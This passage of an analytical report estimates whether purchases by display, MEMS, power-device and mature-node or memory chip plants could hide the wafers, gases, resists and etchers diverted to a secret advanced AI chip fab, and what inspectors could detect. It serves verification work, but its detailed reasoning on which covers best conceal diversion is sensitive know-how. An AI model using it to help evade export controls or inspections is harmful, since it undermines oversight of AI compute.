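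Other changes could shift demand more gradually. Around 2022, Semiconductor Digest reported TECHCET's forecast that NF₃ demand would grow 72 percent in five years, with the caveat that on-site fluorine could interrupt the trend. Plants can also buy fluorine already mixed with nitrogen. SEMI's *HYOSUNG NEOCHEM CO., LTD*, a directory entry for a South Korean supplier, lists a 20 percent mix alongside NF₃. *Silicon Oxide Etching Process of NF3 and F3NO Plasmas* (2021) tested F₃NO on silicon dioxide films and concluded that it could replace NF₃. If display makers found a way to clean with just 5 percent less gas, they would save 460 to 920 tons a year, enough for four to eight reference fabs.

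An inspector therefore needs to know how each plant cleans its chambers before drawing conclusions from its orders. A plant that has switched to fluorine but still buys large amounts of NF₃ would be worth a visit. A chip fab that made its own fluorine would buy about 100 tons of hydrogen fluoride a year instead of the 120 tons of NF₃, so a lack of NF₃ purchases does not rule out a fab.

### Other gases, chemicals and metals

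The table gives a rough guide to whether an advanced chip fab could use what a display plant buys.

| Input | Use in displays | Would the grade serve a chip fab? | Would the container? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur hexafluoride | Etches silicon and silicon nitride | Usually | Yes |
| Silane | Deposits silicon and silicon nitride | Usually | Yes |
| Ammonia | Supplies the nitrogen in silicon nitride | Usually, with further drying | Yes |
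| Developer | Dissolves exposed photoresist | Only after removing traces of metal | Yes |
| Mixed acids | Etch metal wiring | No | Yes |
| Metal targets | Supply the metal for wiring | Rarely | No, wrong shape and size |
| Laser gases | Power the lasers that crystallize silicon | No, different mixture | Yes |

Power companies use more sulfur hexafluoride than either industry, as an insulator in high-voltage equipment. Makers of MEMS sensors also use it for deep etching. *Repurposing of F-gases* puts world emissions of the gas at about 9,000 tons in 2018 and attributes their growth to electrical equipment. The reference fab would use about 70 tons of fluorinated etching gases in all, which would be less than 1 percent of those emissions even if every ton were sulfur hexafluoride.

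Silane for displays adds to the much larger volumes that solar and polysilicon firms handle. Peric's new silane business can trade 500 tons a year, a thousand times the half ton the reference fab would need. Peric also opened a plant that can make 10,000 tons of ultrapure ammonia a year. If the fab used ten times as much ammonia as silane in deposition, it would need 5 tons a year, or 0.05 percent of the plant's capacity.

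Display makers and chipmakers commonly use the same developer, a weak solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide in water. At an assumed 60 milliliters per exposure, the fab would use about 580 tons of the solution a year. Suppliers also sell a concentrate about ten times as strong, of which the fab would need only about 55 tons a year, or three tank trucks. That amount would be easy to miss among a display maker's orders. But the fab would have to remove metal from display-grade developer before using it, as with solar-grade acid.

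Sputtering targets are much harder to divert from display makers to chip fabs. A display target may be a plate or tube several meters long, while a chip fab's machines take disks roughly half a meter across. The metals also differ. Displays use a lot of molybdenum and indium tin oxide, while advanced chips need tantalum, titanium and very pure copper. Peric's annual report says that chip targets need controlled crystal grains as well as extreme purity, and that China still depends on Japanese and American firms for several metals at the highest grades. Melting down a display target would give a fab only the raw metal.

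Display and chip makers both use laser gases that are mostly neon, but the small amounts of other gases determine the wavelength. Display makers typically use xenon and hydrogen chloride for a 308 nm laser, while immersion lithography needs argon and fluorine for 193 nm, so a cylinder mixed for one laser will not run the other. Laser makers also test suppliers individually. In 2025, ASML's laser subsidiary, Cymer, approved Peric's mixture of argon, xenon and neon.

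### What display purchases cannot cover

Most displays are built on glass, so their makers have no reason to order 300 mm silicon wafers. They also buy little or no tungsten hexafluoride. Peric names only chipmakers among its customers for that gas.

Display lithography machines could not print an AI chip. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is roughly:

k₁ × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process. A typical display machine uses light of 365 nm or longer and an aperture of about 0.1. With a k₁ of 0.4, it can print features of about 1.5 microns. An immersion machine uses 193 nm light, an aperture of 1.35 and a k₁ as low as 0.27, which gives 39 nm.

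The wavelength accounts for only a factor of two in that gap. Most of the gap comes from the aperture, which display makers deliberately keep small so that one exposure can cover a large area and the image stays in focus over a depth of tens of microns, even if the glass is slightly uneven. A machine with a shorter-wavelength lamp would still be far too coarse. So would one using fourfold patterning, which would reduce 1.5 microns to about 0.4.

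Displays and advanced chips also need different photoresists. Display resists respond to light between 365 and 436 nm, and their main ingredient absorbs 193 nm light so strongly that little would reach the bottom of the film. Display makers apply them in films more than a micron thick, while an advanced fab's finest layers need films about 100 nm thick. Chip fabs use similar resists for some coarse layers but order cleaner versions. A display maker would have no obvious reason to order resist made for 193 nm light.

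### From LCD to OLED

OLED displays, in which each pixel produces its own light, are replacing LCDs in phones and some televisions. A phone-sized OLED needs faster transistors, so the maker melts the silicon film with a laser to crystallize it. The maker may also put the display through ten or more rounds of patterning, and usually seals the finished display under more films to keep out water. These steps together use more silane, ammonia and cleaning gas per square meter than an LCD needs.

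Plants that make OLED phone displays process much less glass, however. A common plant size is 45,000 sheets a month, each 1.5 by 1.85 meters, which comes to 1.5 million square meters a year. If such a plant used twice as much NF₃ per square meter as the average display plant, it would need 120 to 240 tons a year. Supplying the reference fab as well would raise its purchases by 50 to 100 percent, compared with 11 to 21 percent for the large television-panel plant. The change to OLED increases gas use per square meter of display, but it makes diversion easier to see at a single phone-display plant.

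OLED makers still print on glass, with features larger than a micron and the same families of resist, so the switch to OLED gives no new cover for wafers or advanced lithography. The exception is the tiny OLED display in some headsets, which is built on a silicon wafer. A mature-node chip line makes the transistors on that wafer, and an inspector would find the wafer among that line's purchases.

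## MEMS sensors: small volumes and deep-etching tools

MEMS makers work on silicon wafers, as chipmakers do, but the whole MEMS industry processes only about as much silicon in a year as one large chip factory. Yole Group's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2026* (2026) estimates that the industry processed 3.4 million wafers in 2025 and shipped 33 billion devices for $17.1 billion. That is almost 10,000 devices per wafer and about 50 cents per device.

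Most of these devices have a part that moves. An accelerometer has a tiny weight on silicon springs and measures how far the weight shifts. A pressure sensor has a thin membrane that bends, and a microphone has one that vibrates. The radio filters in a phone contain slivers of material that vibrate at one frequency, which lets signals at that frequency through and blocks others.

### Etching deep into silicon

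To shape a weight or free a membrane, the maker often has to cut tens or hundreds of microns into the wafer while keeping the walls vertical. A fluorine plasma alone would etch sideways as well as down. Most makers solve this with the Bosch process. Laermer and Schilp, two engineers at the German company Bosch, invented it in 1996, according to *Reduced Etch Lag and High Aspect Ratios by Deep Reactive Ion Etching*.

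The process alternates two gases, as *Recent Advances in Reactive Ion Etching and Applications of High-Aspect-Ratio Microfabrication* explains. Sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆) etches the exposed silicon for about a second. The machine then switches to octafluorocyclobutane (C₄F₈), which coats every surface with a Teflon-like polymer. When the SF₆ returns, ions from the plasma strike the bottom of the trench and clear its polymer but mostly miss the walls. The fluorine can therefore etch only downward, and the cycle repeats until the trench is deep enough.

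The deep-etching recipe in *Optimization Method for the Synergistic Control of DRIE Process Parameters* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 seconds of C₄F₈ and 5 seconds of SF₆ in each cycle. A hundred cycles cut a trench 5 microns wide and 77 microns deep. The stated flows come to about 33 grams of SF₆ and 4 grams of C₄F₈ for a 100 mm wafer. Going from 100 to 180 cycles added only 18 microns of depth, because fresh gas does not easily reach the bottom of a narrow trench.

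In the next step, called release, hydrofluoric acid dissolves a layer of oxide under the moving part to free it. A drying liquid can pull the part down and stick it to the wafer, so makers often use the acid as a vapor. Finally, they bond a second wafer on top as a lid, which keeps out dust and seals in the right pressure.

### Too few wafers, and mostly the wrong size

MEMS makers mainly use 150 or 200 mm wafers. The 3.4 million wafers would have a total area of 93 million square inches (MSI) if all were 150 mm, or 166 MSI if all were 200 mm. The reference fab's 13 MSI would be 8 to 14 percent of that total. With a 2 percent forecast error, an inspector could detect a diversion of 5.9 percent, so the diversion needed to supply one reference fab would be detectable even in the world total for MEMS.

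MEMS demand in a single country would hide even less. Yole Group's *Greater China MEMS Industry On the Rise* counts 338,000 MEMS wafers in Greater China in 2024, or 9 to 16 million square inches (MSI) of silicon, which is about as much as the reference fab would need.

These figures overstate how well MEMS could serve as a cover, because the reference fab needs 300 mm wafers and few MEMS makers have a reason to order them. eeNews Europe's *MEMS will be made on 300mm wafers says Bosch exec* describes Bosch's main MEMS plant, which opened in 2010 and runs on 200 mm wafers. Laermer expected an eventual move to 300 mm but noted the cost of building or buying such a fab. Some makers are only now moving away from 150 mm wafers. By 2027, TSMC will close a 150 mm line that has made MEMS, and it is moving the line's customers to 200 mm, according to IBS Electronics' *TSMC to phase out 6 inch wafer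 production*.

The move to 300 mm wafers has started, though. Yole Intelligence's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2024* (2024) listed "300mm confirmed" among its headlines. The American MEMS foundry Rogue Valley Microdevices planned to start production in 2025 at a Florida plant that can handle 300 mm wafers, according to a SEMI conference abstract (2024). PIC Magazine's *Accelerating MEMS and Photonics Scaling* says that much of the industry still relies on smaller wafers and older tools.

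If a tenth of the world's MEMS production moved to 300 mm wafers, it would need 85,000 to 150,000 of them a year. Supplying the reference fab as well would roughly double those orders. An inspector could also check which plants have a reason to order 300 mm wafers, since SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* tracks wafer-size conversions at individual fabs.

### Gas demand

MEMS makers use far more SF₆ per square meter of wafer than chipmakers do. The US rule for estimating emissions (eCFR) gives 1.86 kg of SF₆ per square meter for MEMS and 0.20 kg for chips. It also assumes that a fifth of the SF₆ leaves a MEMS etcher unreacted. If the 1.86 kg is measured before any abatement, the maker must have bought 9.3 kg for each square meter. Wang and colleagues' 100-cycle etch works out to 4.2 kg per square meter, so 9.3 kg is plausible for devices that need deeper or multiple etches.

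The same method gives about 6 tons of SF₆ a year for the reference fab. That is probably too low, because the rule's factors are averages over many kinds of chip. For carbon tetrafluoride, they give a sixth of the estimate based on TSMC's emissions. If the SF₆ estimate is too low by the same factor, the fab would use about 35 tons a year.

The table compares the reference fab with the whole MEMS industry. The lower MEMS figures are calculated assuming 150 mm wafers, and the higher ones assuming 200 mm wafers.

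| Input | World MEMS demand per year | Reference fab per year | Diversion share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer area | 93–166 MSI | 13 MSI | 8–14% | Ignores wafer diameter |
| SF₆ | 560–990 t | 6–35 t | 0.6–6% | Official emission factors |
| C₄F₈ | 23–41 t | 7 t | 17–31% | A tenth of the fab's etching gas is C₄F₈ |
| NF₃ | 85–150 t | 120 t | 80–140% | MEMS use a tenth as much per square meter |
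| Hydrofluoric acid, pure | 53–94 t | 88 t | 94–166% | MEMS release dissolves 2 microns of oxide and wastes 99% of the acid |

The last three rows are guesses. MEMS would give useful cover for NF₃ and hydrofluoric acid only if those figures were wrong by a factor of more than ten, but for C₄F₈ a factor of three to five would be enough. For SF₆, MEMS may already give enough cover. With a 2 percent forecast error, the smallest diversion an inspector could detect in world MEMS demand would be 33 to 58 tons, about as much as the fab's highest likely use, or more. But this adds little to a violator's options, because power companies already buy much more SF₆.

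A MEMS plant's SF₆ use is hard to estimate from its size because, according to Yole Group, each MEMS product typically needs its own manufacturing process. A plant that starts 30,000 wafers of 200 mm a month would use about 105 tons of SF₆ a year at the official rate. If it made microphones and etched 400 microns into every wafer at Wang and colleagues' rate, it would use more than twice that. A plant making radio filters might use very little. An inspector who knew only that a plant made MEMS could therefore misjudge its SF₆ use by more than the reference fab's total use.

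### The same etchers make the connections in HBM

Through-silicon vias, which are vertical copper-filled holes, connect the memory dies in an HBM stack. Many AI chips also sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with its own vias that connects the processor to its memory.

Makers etch these holes with the Bosch process, which alternates gases. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes vias made this way that are 10 microns wide and about 45 microns deep. The maker lines each hole with an insulator, fills it with copper and glues the wafer face down to a carrier. It then thins the wafer by grinding the back, and exposes the tips of the copper with a further etch, called a reveal etch. After that, it can cut out the dies and stack them.

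The factory would need few etchers. Suppose each processor uses five HBM stacks, as the 80 GB H100 does, each with eight memory dies and a base die. If a wafer yields 500 good dies, the reference fab's 1.5 to 4.6 million processors would need 135,000 to 414,000 wafers of HBM a year. Etching vias 55 microns deep at 7 microns a minute takes about 8 minutes per wafer, or 10 with handling. A chamber running 7,000 hours a year could therefore process 42,000 wafers, so 3 to 10 chambers would be enough. Etching the interposers as well might double that. Since one machine can hold several chambers, the factory might need only a few machines.

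MEMS makers have many more deep-etching chambers than the HBM line would need. If the average MEMS wafer spends 20 minutes in a deep etcher, the industry needs about 160 chambers, about 16 of them in Greater China. The HBM line's chambers would equal 2 to 6 percent of the world's MEMS chambers but 20 to 60 percent of Greater China's. Etching the HBM vias would also take roughly 30 to 90 tons of SF₆ a year, probably more than the reference fab itself would use.

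MEMS therefore offers much better cover for a few etchers than for a year's supply of wafers. Other industries that buy deep etchers add to this cover. MarketPublishers' *Global Deep Silicon Etcher Market Research Report 2024* (2024) lists advanced packaging, radio chips, power devices and photonics as markets alongside MEMS. It names 13 suppliers, including the Chinese firms NAURA and AMEC, whose domestic sales would not appear in customs records.

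### Can specifications tell the tools apart?

The US export rule published in the Federal Register (2024) is meant to separate etchers for advanced packaging from etchers for older kinds of via. It controls machines designed to etch vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with less than 2 percent variation across the wafer. Deep etchers for MEMS can meet all three thresholds.

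| Measure | US threshold for via etchers | Recent deep etchers | Wang and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth divided by width | At least 10 | Typically 15, up to 50 | 22 |
| Etch rate (microns per minute) | More than 7 | 20–25 | About 7 |
| Variation across the wafer | Less than 2% | About 1% | 3.1% |

Some vias also fall below the threshold. *Process development and optimization for high-aspect ratio through-silicon via (TSV) etch* describes vias 6 microns wide and 55 deep, a depth-to-width ratio of about 9. The vias in *Chip Scale Review* have a ratio of 4.5. The ratio and the etch rate depend on the recipe and the pattern as well as the machine, so a seller could describe the same etcher in different ways. The rule separates the two groups by whether the machine is designed for vias, which performance figures alone cannot establish.

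Wafer diameter is a better clue because HBM makers use 300 mm wafers. If a company with only 200 mm MEMS lines ordered a 300 mm deep etcher, the order would need an explanation. This clue will become less useful as more MEMS makers move to 300 mm. The Florida plant plans to offer through-silicon vias and wafer-level packaging along with MEMS, so it would have a lawful reason to own nearly everything on the list.

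Tools for the reveal etch, which exposes copper vias in a thinned wafer, are more distinctive. According to the Federal Register, they detect when to stop etching and correct for uneven grinding across the wafer. A MEMS maker has little use for these features unless it thins wafers around copper vias.

MEMS bonding machines can do only some of the bonding an AI chip factory needs. A MEMS bonder presses two whole wafers together, often with an alignment error of a micron or more. With suitable adhesives and fixtures, it might attach a memory wafer to its carrier for thinning. Stacking HBM usually takes a different machine, which picks up individual dies and bonds each one in place with heat and pressure. The newest method, hybrid bonding, joins copper pads directly and needs much finer alignment than attaching a MEMS lid does.

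A violator who moved used MEMS tools to an HBM line would also have to deal with contamination. According to the SEMI abstract, MEMS makers often use materials that are incompatible with ordinary chipmaking, which makes it nearly impossible to run both in the same facility. A used etcher might need new chamber parts before it could safely process memory wafers. An inspector's most useful check is probably to visit the MEMS plant and use serial numbers to see whether the etchers it bought are still there.

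### What MEMS purchases cannot cover

MEMS makers have no obvious use for the lithography machines that print AI chips. Wang and colleagues' trenches were 5 to 25 microns wide, and even the finer parts of most MEMS are far larger than the features of a 7 nm chip.

MEMS makers also have little reason to buy the machines that form advanced transistors. The US rule covers tools that implant dopants into the sides of upright silicon fins, and tools that heat a wafer for about a millisecond to activate the dopants without spreading them. Most MEMS sensors need a circuit to read their signals, but makers usually build it on a separate mature-node chip, so any transistor tools for that circuit belong in the records of the mature-node line.

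The control list covers single-wafer cleaners that dry with supercritical carbon dioxide, a dense fluid with no surface tension. Chipmakers use it because a drying liquid can topple an advanced chip's tall, narrow structures. MEMS makers use the same method to stop released parts from sticking, but their dryers are often small batch machines, so a 300 mm production model would be an odd purchase for most of them.

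### Power devices and LEDs

Makers of power devices, the chips that switch large currents in cars and chargers, also use many older wafer sizes. Bosch says many automotive power and analog processes remain on 200 mm wafers, although it also uses 300 mm. LED makers mostly grow their devices on sapphire, commonly 100 or 150 mm across. Both industries buy gases that a chip fab needs, including silane and fluorinated etching gases, and LED makers use a lot of very pure ammonia. Like MEMS demand, their demand could hide the diversion of some gases and a few etchers, but not advanced lithography tools. Makers of power devices on 300 mm silicon are the main exception, because they can lawfully order wafers of the diameter the reference fab needs.

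## Mature-node chips and memory: the same materials at the same grade

Most 300 mm fabs make memory or mature-node chips, and only a small share make power devices. Demand from the memory and mature-node fabs gives an undeclared fab its best cover for materials, because their supplies need little or no upgrading. For example, a 28 nm line uses far purer hydrofluoric acid than a solar plant does, since even small traces of metal would ruin the line's chips.

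The two relevant kinds of memory are DRAM and flash. DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. Flash keeps its data when the power is off, and its makers stack the cells in hundreds of layers.

### Capacity by country and process

SEMI (2023) forecast that the world's fabs would be able to process 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026, and gave each region's share. SEMI (2025) expected capacity to grow 7 percent a year and reach 11.1 million in 2028, which implies about 9.7 million in 2026, close to the earlier world total.

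| Region | 300 mm capacity in 2026 (wafers a month) | Reference fab's share |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6 million | 0.10% |
| China | 2.4 million | 0.42% |
| South Korea | 2.2 million | 0.45% |
| Taiwan | 2.0 million | 0.50% |
| Japan | 1.2 million | 0.87% |
| Americas | 0.86 million | 1.2% |
| Europe and the Middle East | 0.67 million | 1.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 0.38 million | 2.6% |

If these fabs ran full and an inspector could forecast their wafer purchases to within 2 percent, the smallest detectable diversion would be enough wafers to supply about 14 reference fabs in China, 13 in South Korea and 12 in Taiwan. But fabs do not always run full. If China's went from 80 to 90 percent of capacity, they would start another 240,000 wafers a month, the same number as 24 reference fabs.

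Little of this capacity is leading-edge. SEMI forecast in 2025 that capacity at 7 nm and below would be 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, and SEMI (2026) puts memory capacity at 4.1 million. That leaves about 4.3 million for everything else, mostly chips made on older processes. Together, memory and this remainder are about 840 times the reference fab's capacity.

Some older processes would hide diverted materials better than others. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, processes at 40 nm and below depend on immersion lithography, so fabs running coarser processes have little reason to buy immersion photoresist. In January, SEMI (2025) forecast 2025 capacity of 15 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month at 8 to 45 nm and 14 million at 50 nm and above. The reference fab's 22,500 wafers a month, counted the same way, would be 0.15 percent of the 8 to 45 nm capacity.

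The OECD's breakdown by chip type gives higher shares for advanced logic, which it defines as anything below 20 nm. The reference fab would equal 1.5 percent of Taiwan's advanced-logic capacity, 2.7 percent of America's and 5.8 percent of China's. The Chinese share is almost exactly the smallest that an inspector with a 2 percent forecast error could detect. But that inspector would have to separate advanced fabs' purchases from those of 28 nm lines, which often buy the same products from the same suppliers.

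### Gaps in the capacity data

To predict a fab's purchases, an inspector needs to know which processes the fab runs and how many wafers go through each. Published capacity figures often do not show this.

SEMI's database gives one feature size per fab, usually the finest. The OECD describes how a fab that SEMI lists at 40 nm could appear in TechInsights' database at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm, with a rough share for each. The sources also differ on how many processes a company has. Samsung's website lists eleven logic processes for its contract chipmaking business, while SEMI lists five and TechInsights lists eight. Samsung's 7 nm process, the most relevant one here, is in neither database.

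Listing a fab by only its finest process makes its lawful needs look larger than they are. A 28 nm wafer needs perhaps 8 immersion exposures, and a 65 nm wafer generally needs none. Suppose SEMI lists a fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month at 28 nm, but 30,000 of those wafers are at 65 nm. An inspector would expect 400,000 immersion exposures a month, when the true number is 160,000. A 7 nm wafer made without EUV needs about 35 exposures, so the reference fab needs 350,000 a month. The inspector's overestimate of 240,000 exposures would therefore be enough to hide about two-thirds of the reference fab's immersion resist.

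For China, by contrast, the OECD thinks real capacity is probably higher than its estimate, because Chinese companies have little incentive to disclose it and the commercial databases have sometimes added investments only after the press reported them. An inspector using those databases would underestimate demand and might mistake an ordinary new fab's purchases for diversion.

Capacity figures by chip type are no more precise. The OECD counts a fab's full capacity under every type of chip it can make, so adding China's figures for the six types counts some capacity more than once and gives 17.8 million wafers a month. Kotasthane (2025), in *The Chip Landscape*, a summary of the OECD study, reads China's total from one of its charts as 12 to 13 million. SEMI (2024) forecast 10.1 million for the whole country in 2025. The OECD includes research lines and uses newer data, which may explain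 part of the gap, but the gap is at least 1.9 million wafers a month, equal to 84 reference fabs.

The OECD also left 375 fabs out of its comparison of chip types because it could not tell what they make. It gives no confidence intervals because the underlying numbers are informed guesses by the data providers. The guesses also change often. The latest edition of SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), which covers 424 fabs and lines, revised the entries for 163 of them after about three months.

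### Which materials are interchangeable

Companies do not publish how much material each process uses per wafer. The ratios below for a 7 nm process without EUV are rough estimates based on the number and length of the process steps.

**Wafers.** Every 300 mm line uses one production wafer per wafer start, but the type of wafer varies. According to SEMI, leading-edge logic uses epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of silicon grown on top, while HBM uses polished wafers without that layer. Many 28 nm lines also use epitaxial wafers, and ordinary DRAM and flash lines mostly use polished ones. Memory wafers are still a fairly close substitute for logic wafers, because advanced DRAM also needs very flat, clean silicon, and the machines that grow the extra layer resemble ones an advanced fab already uses to build transistors. Wafers for power devices are a poorer substitute because many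 have heavily doped silicon and a thick top layer designed to withstand high voltages.

**Laser gases.** Most lithography machines in these fabs use either a 193 nm argon-fluorine laser or a 248 nm krypton-fluorine laser. Both gas mixtures are more than 95 percent neon. A 28 nm line and a DRAM line each use both lasers, and a flash line uses mostly the 248 nm one. A 7 nm line can use the same grade of gas, provided the laser maker has approved the supplier.

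A 7 nm wafer made without EUV goes through roughly 105 exposures, compared with perhaps 45 for a 28 nm or flash wafer and 60 for DRAM, so it needs about twice as much neon. If a laser uses 100,000 liters of gas a year, it needs about 90 kg of neon. The reference fab would have fewer than ten such lasers, so it would use less than a ton a year. TECHCET estimated that the world's chipmakers used about 540 tons in 2021, so the fab would use less than 0.2 percent of that amount.

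Neon purchases are a poor guide to how much lithography a fab does, because a fab that recycles half its neon buys half as much for the same number of exposures. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, chipmakers found new suppliers and recycled more gas.

All four kinds of production line use many of the same fluorinated etching gases, including carbon tetrafluoride and octafluorocyclobutane, at similar purity. A 28 nm wafer probably needs about half as much of these gases as a 7 nm wafer because it has fewer layers, and a DRAM wafer falls somewhere between.

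Flash lines can use as much etch gas per wafer as a 7 nm line, or more. Flash makers have to etch narrow holes through the whole stack of layers, which can take an hour per wafer, while most logic etches take a minute or two. An hour at 200 cubic centimeters a minute uses about 90 grams of hexafluorobutadiene, a common gas for such etches. By the earlier estimates, a 7 nm wafer uses about 60 grams of octafluorocyclobutane, which does a similar job.

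All four kinds of production line use photoresists for 365 and 248 nm light on their coarser layers. A logic line has little need, however, for the thick 248 nm resist that flash makers use to cut the edges of their stacks into steps.

An immersion resist made for 28 nm chips can be close to what a 7 nm production line needs. Multi-patterning makes the finished pattern finer, but each exposure still prints lines about 80 nm apart or more, near the limit of the machine. The lines in the lowest metal wiring on a 28 nm chip are similarly spaced, about 90 nm apart. Chips at 7 nm need smoother line edges, so engineers would prefer a newer resist, but they could probably make some working chips with the older one.

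Chip plants differ much more in how much of each material they use than in which materials they use. A 7 nm wafer needs about 35 immersion exposures, compared with perhaps 8 for 28 nm, 18 for DRAM and 5 for flash. If a 28 nm plant that starts 40,000 wafers a month also supplied the reference fab, it would have to buy 25 percent more wafers but more than twice as much immersion resist. The fab's demand would still be hard to see in the world total. If all memory is counted in SEMI's 8 to 45 nm group, that group needs about 68 million immersion exposures a month at these rates, and the reference fab would need 0.5 percent of that number.

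**Deposition precursors.** All four kinds of line use the same silane, ammonia and common compounds for depositing oxide. A flash stack can be 10 microns thick, more than three times the 3 microns of film assumed earlier for an advanced wafer. A flash line therefore probably uses more of these materials per wafer than a 7 nm line.

Flash production also provides most of the cover for tungsten hexafluoride. A stack with 200 tungsten layers, each 20 nm thick and spread over three-fifths of the wafer, contains about six times as much tungsten as two 200 nm films across a logic wafer. At a flash plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month, the reference fab's needs would add less than 2 percent to the plant's purchases of the gas. Some flash makers are starting to replace tungsten with molybdenum, which will reduce this cover.

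A chip factory's node alone is not enough to predict whether it buys hafnium compounds. Some 28 nm processes use hafnium oxide to insulate the transistor's gate, as 7 nm processes do, while others use an older insulator and need no hafnium. DRAM makers buy zirconium and sometimes hafnium compounds for their capacitors, often in a different chemical form from those used for gates. Flash makers generally buy much less of either.

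**Acids and slurries.** Lines for 28 nm and advanced memory already buy Grade 4 or 5 acids for many steps, so purification is much less of an obstacle than with solar-grade acid. Their polishing slurries for oxide, tungsten and copper are also similar to those an AI chip factory would use, though suppliers adjust them for particular customers. A 7 nm wafer probably needs about twice as much acid and slurry as a 28 nm wafer.

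The table gives the product match and the ratio for each kind of line. A ratio of 2 means that a 7 nm wafer uses twice as much as the other wafer.

| Input | 28 nm line | DRAM line | Flash line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | Often the same, 1 | Usually no extra layer, 1 | Usually no extra layer, 1 |
| Neon | Same, 2–3 | Same, 1.5–2 | Same, 2–3 |
| Fluorinated etching gases | Mostly the same, 2 | Mostly the same, 1–1.5 | Mostly the same, 0.5–1 |
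| Immersion photoresist | Similar, 4 | Similar, 2 | Similar, 7 |
| Silane and common precursors | Same, 1.5–2 | Same, 1–1.5 | Same, about 0.3 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Same, about 1 | Same, about 1 | Same, about 0.2 |
| Acids and slurries | Mostly the same, 2 | Mostly the same, 1–2 | Mostly the same, 1–2 |

### How the cover is growing

In its latest outlook, SEMI forecasts that 300 mm capacity will grow by about 8 percent a year from 2027 through 2029. On a base of 9.6 million wafers, the first year's growth would equal the capacity of 77 reference fabs. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports SEMI's forecast that 13 new 300 mm fabs or lines will start up in 2026 and 23 in 2027.

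Much of the mature-node growth is in China. According to the OECD, planned and unfinished Chinese mature-logic fabs, some of which may never open, would have a combined capacity of 810,000 8-inch wafers a month, equal to 36 reference fabs. SEMI forecasts that China's share of world capacity at 22 to 40 nm will rise from 37 percent in 2026 to 42 percent by 2028, according to Inside Retail Asia's *How will China's chip growth reshape global retail supply chains* (2026). These are the mature processes that use immersion lithography, so this growth makes it easier to hide diverted resist and 193 nm laser gas as well as wafers.

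Some mature production is also moving to 300 mm wafers, the size an advanced fab needs. TSMC and Samsung announced in February 2026 that they would cut back 8-inch lines, while SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip are expanding mature production on 300 mm wafers, according to Kuaikeji's *China Takes Three of the World's Top Ten Foundry Places* (2026). SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts 8-inch capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month. Moving 5 percent of that capacity to 300 mm would create lawful demand for about 176,000 300 mm wafers a month, as many as almost 18 reference fabs would use.

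Demand for AI adds to this growth. Memory makers are expanding to supply HBM and other chips for data centers, and the OECD lists planned and unfinished memory fabs in South Korea equal to 105 reference fabs. AI servers also need power-management chips, which fabs mostly make on mature processes. JRJ's *World's Top Ten Foundries' Output Value Rose 11.5 Percent in Q2 2026* (2026), which reports figures from the research firm TrendForce, says demand for these chips was helping to tighten some mature capacity. SEMI also reported AI-related growth in wafers for power devices and for photonic chips, which handle light.

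The growth in memory also helps hide the 11,000 to 35,000 wafers a month needed to make HBM for the reference fab's processors. These would be the same kind of wafer that other HBM makers buy. SEMI forecast world DRAM capacity in 2025 equal to about 2 million 300 mm wafers a month, so the diverted wafers would be 0.6 to 1.7 percent of the total.

Lawful fabs may also be buying more materials per wafer. In 2025, sales of lithography materials and wet chemicals grew by double digits, according to SEMI (2026), while the area of silicon shipped grew by 5.8 percent. Higher prices may explain some of the difference, but SEMI also points to more intensive processing. An inspector who treated a rise in chemical purchases per wafer as a sign of secret advanced production would therefore have many innocent cases to investigate.

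The boom does make it easier to check a fab's wafer purchases against its capacity. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, describes Chinese foundries, which make chips for other companies, running mature lines at full capacity in the first half of 2026. A full fab has no lawful use for wafers beyond its capacity, except to build up stocks, while a half-empty fab could buy many more wafers than it used without exceeding its capacity.

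### Sites that make both mature and advanced chips

The OECD found that 96 percent of advanced-logic fabs make no other type of chip, while about 75 percent of mature-logic fabs also make other types. But a chipmaker can put several fabs on one site. TSMC's Fab 15 complex in Taichung, for example, has made both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The OECD also classes all logic below 20 nm as advanced, so a fab that runs both 14 nm and 7 nm counts as making only advanced logic.

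If a declared chipmaker bought supplies for a hidden fab at a separate site, trucks would have to carry them there, and the chipmaker's stocks would not match its own use. Any delivery of chip-grade gas to an address with no declared fab would be suspicious, however small.

When a hidden AI chip line shares a site with a declared fab, diverted supplies never have to leave the site. Suppliers deliver to the declared fab, and the same tanks and pipes can feed both lines. The hidden line's electricity, water and waste are also mixed with the rest of the site's. An inspector therefore can't rely on the delivery address to detect diversion and has to judge whether the quantities fit the declared production.

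Suppose a declared site starts 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm. It could secretly add 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, or convert a quarter of its existing production to 7 nm. The table shows how much the site's purchases would rise in each case. The last column gives the largest forecast error at which the conversion could still be detected.

| Input | Rise if the site adds a line | Rise if it converts a quarter | Largest usable forecast error for a conversion |
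|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 25% | 0% | Cannot detect |
| Fluorinated etching gases | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| All photoresist | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| Immersion photoresist | 109% | 84% | 29% |

Wafer purchases would not reveal a conversion, even to an inspector with perfect records. Purchases of immersion resist would reveal it best, because a 7 nm wafer needs many more immersion exposures than a 28 nm one. The uncertainty in the ratios matters less here, because even if a 7 nm wafer needed only twice as much immersion resist, purchases would rise by 25 percent.

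A large rise can also have a lawful cause. If the site had been making 65 nm chips on half its wafers and switched those wafers to 28 nm, its immersion exposures would double, from 160,000 to 320,000 a month. The secret conversion would then raise the monthly total from 320,000 to 590,000. The OECD says that mixed fabs can shift production as the market changes, so an inspector would need records of how many wafers the site ran on each process.

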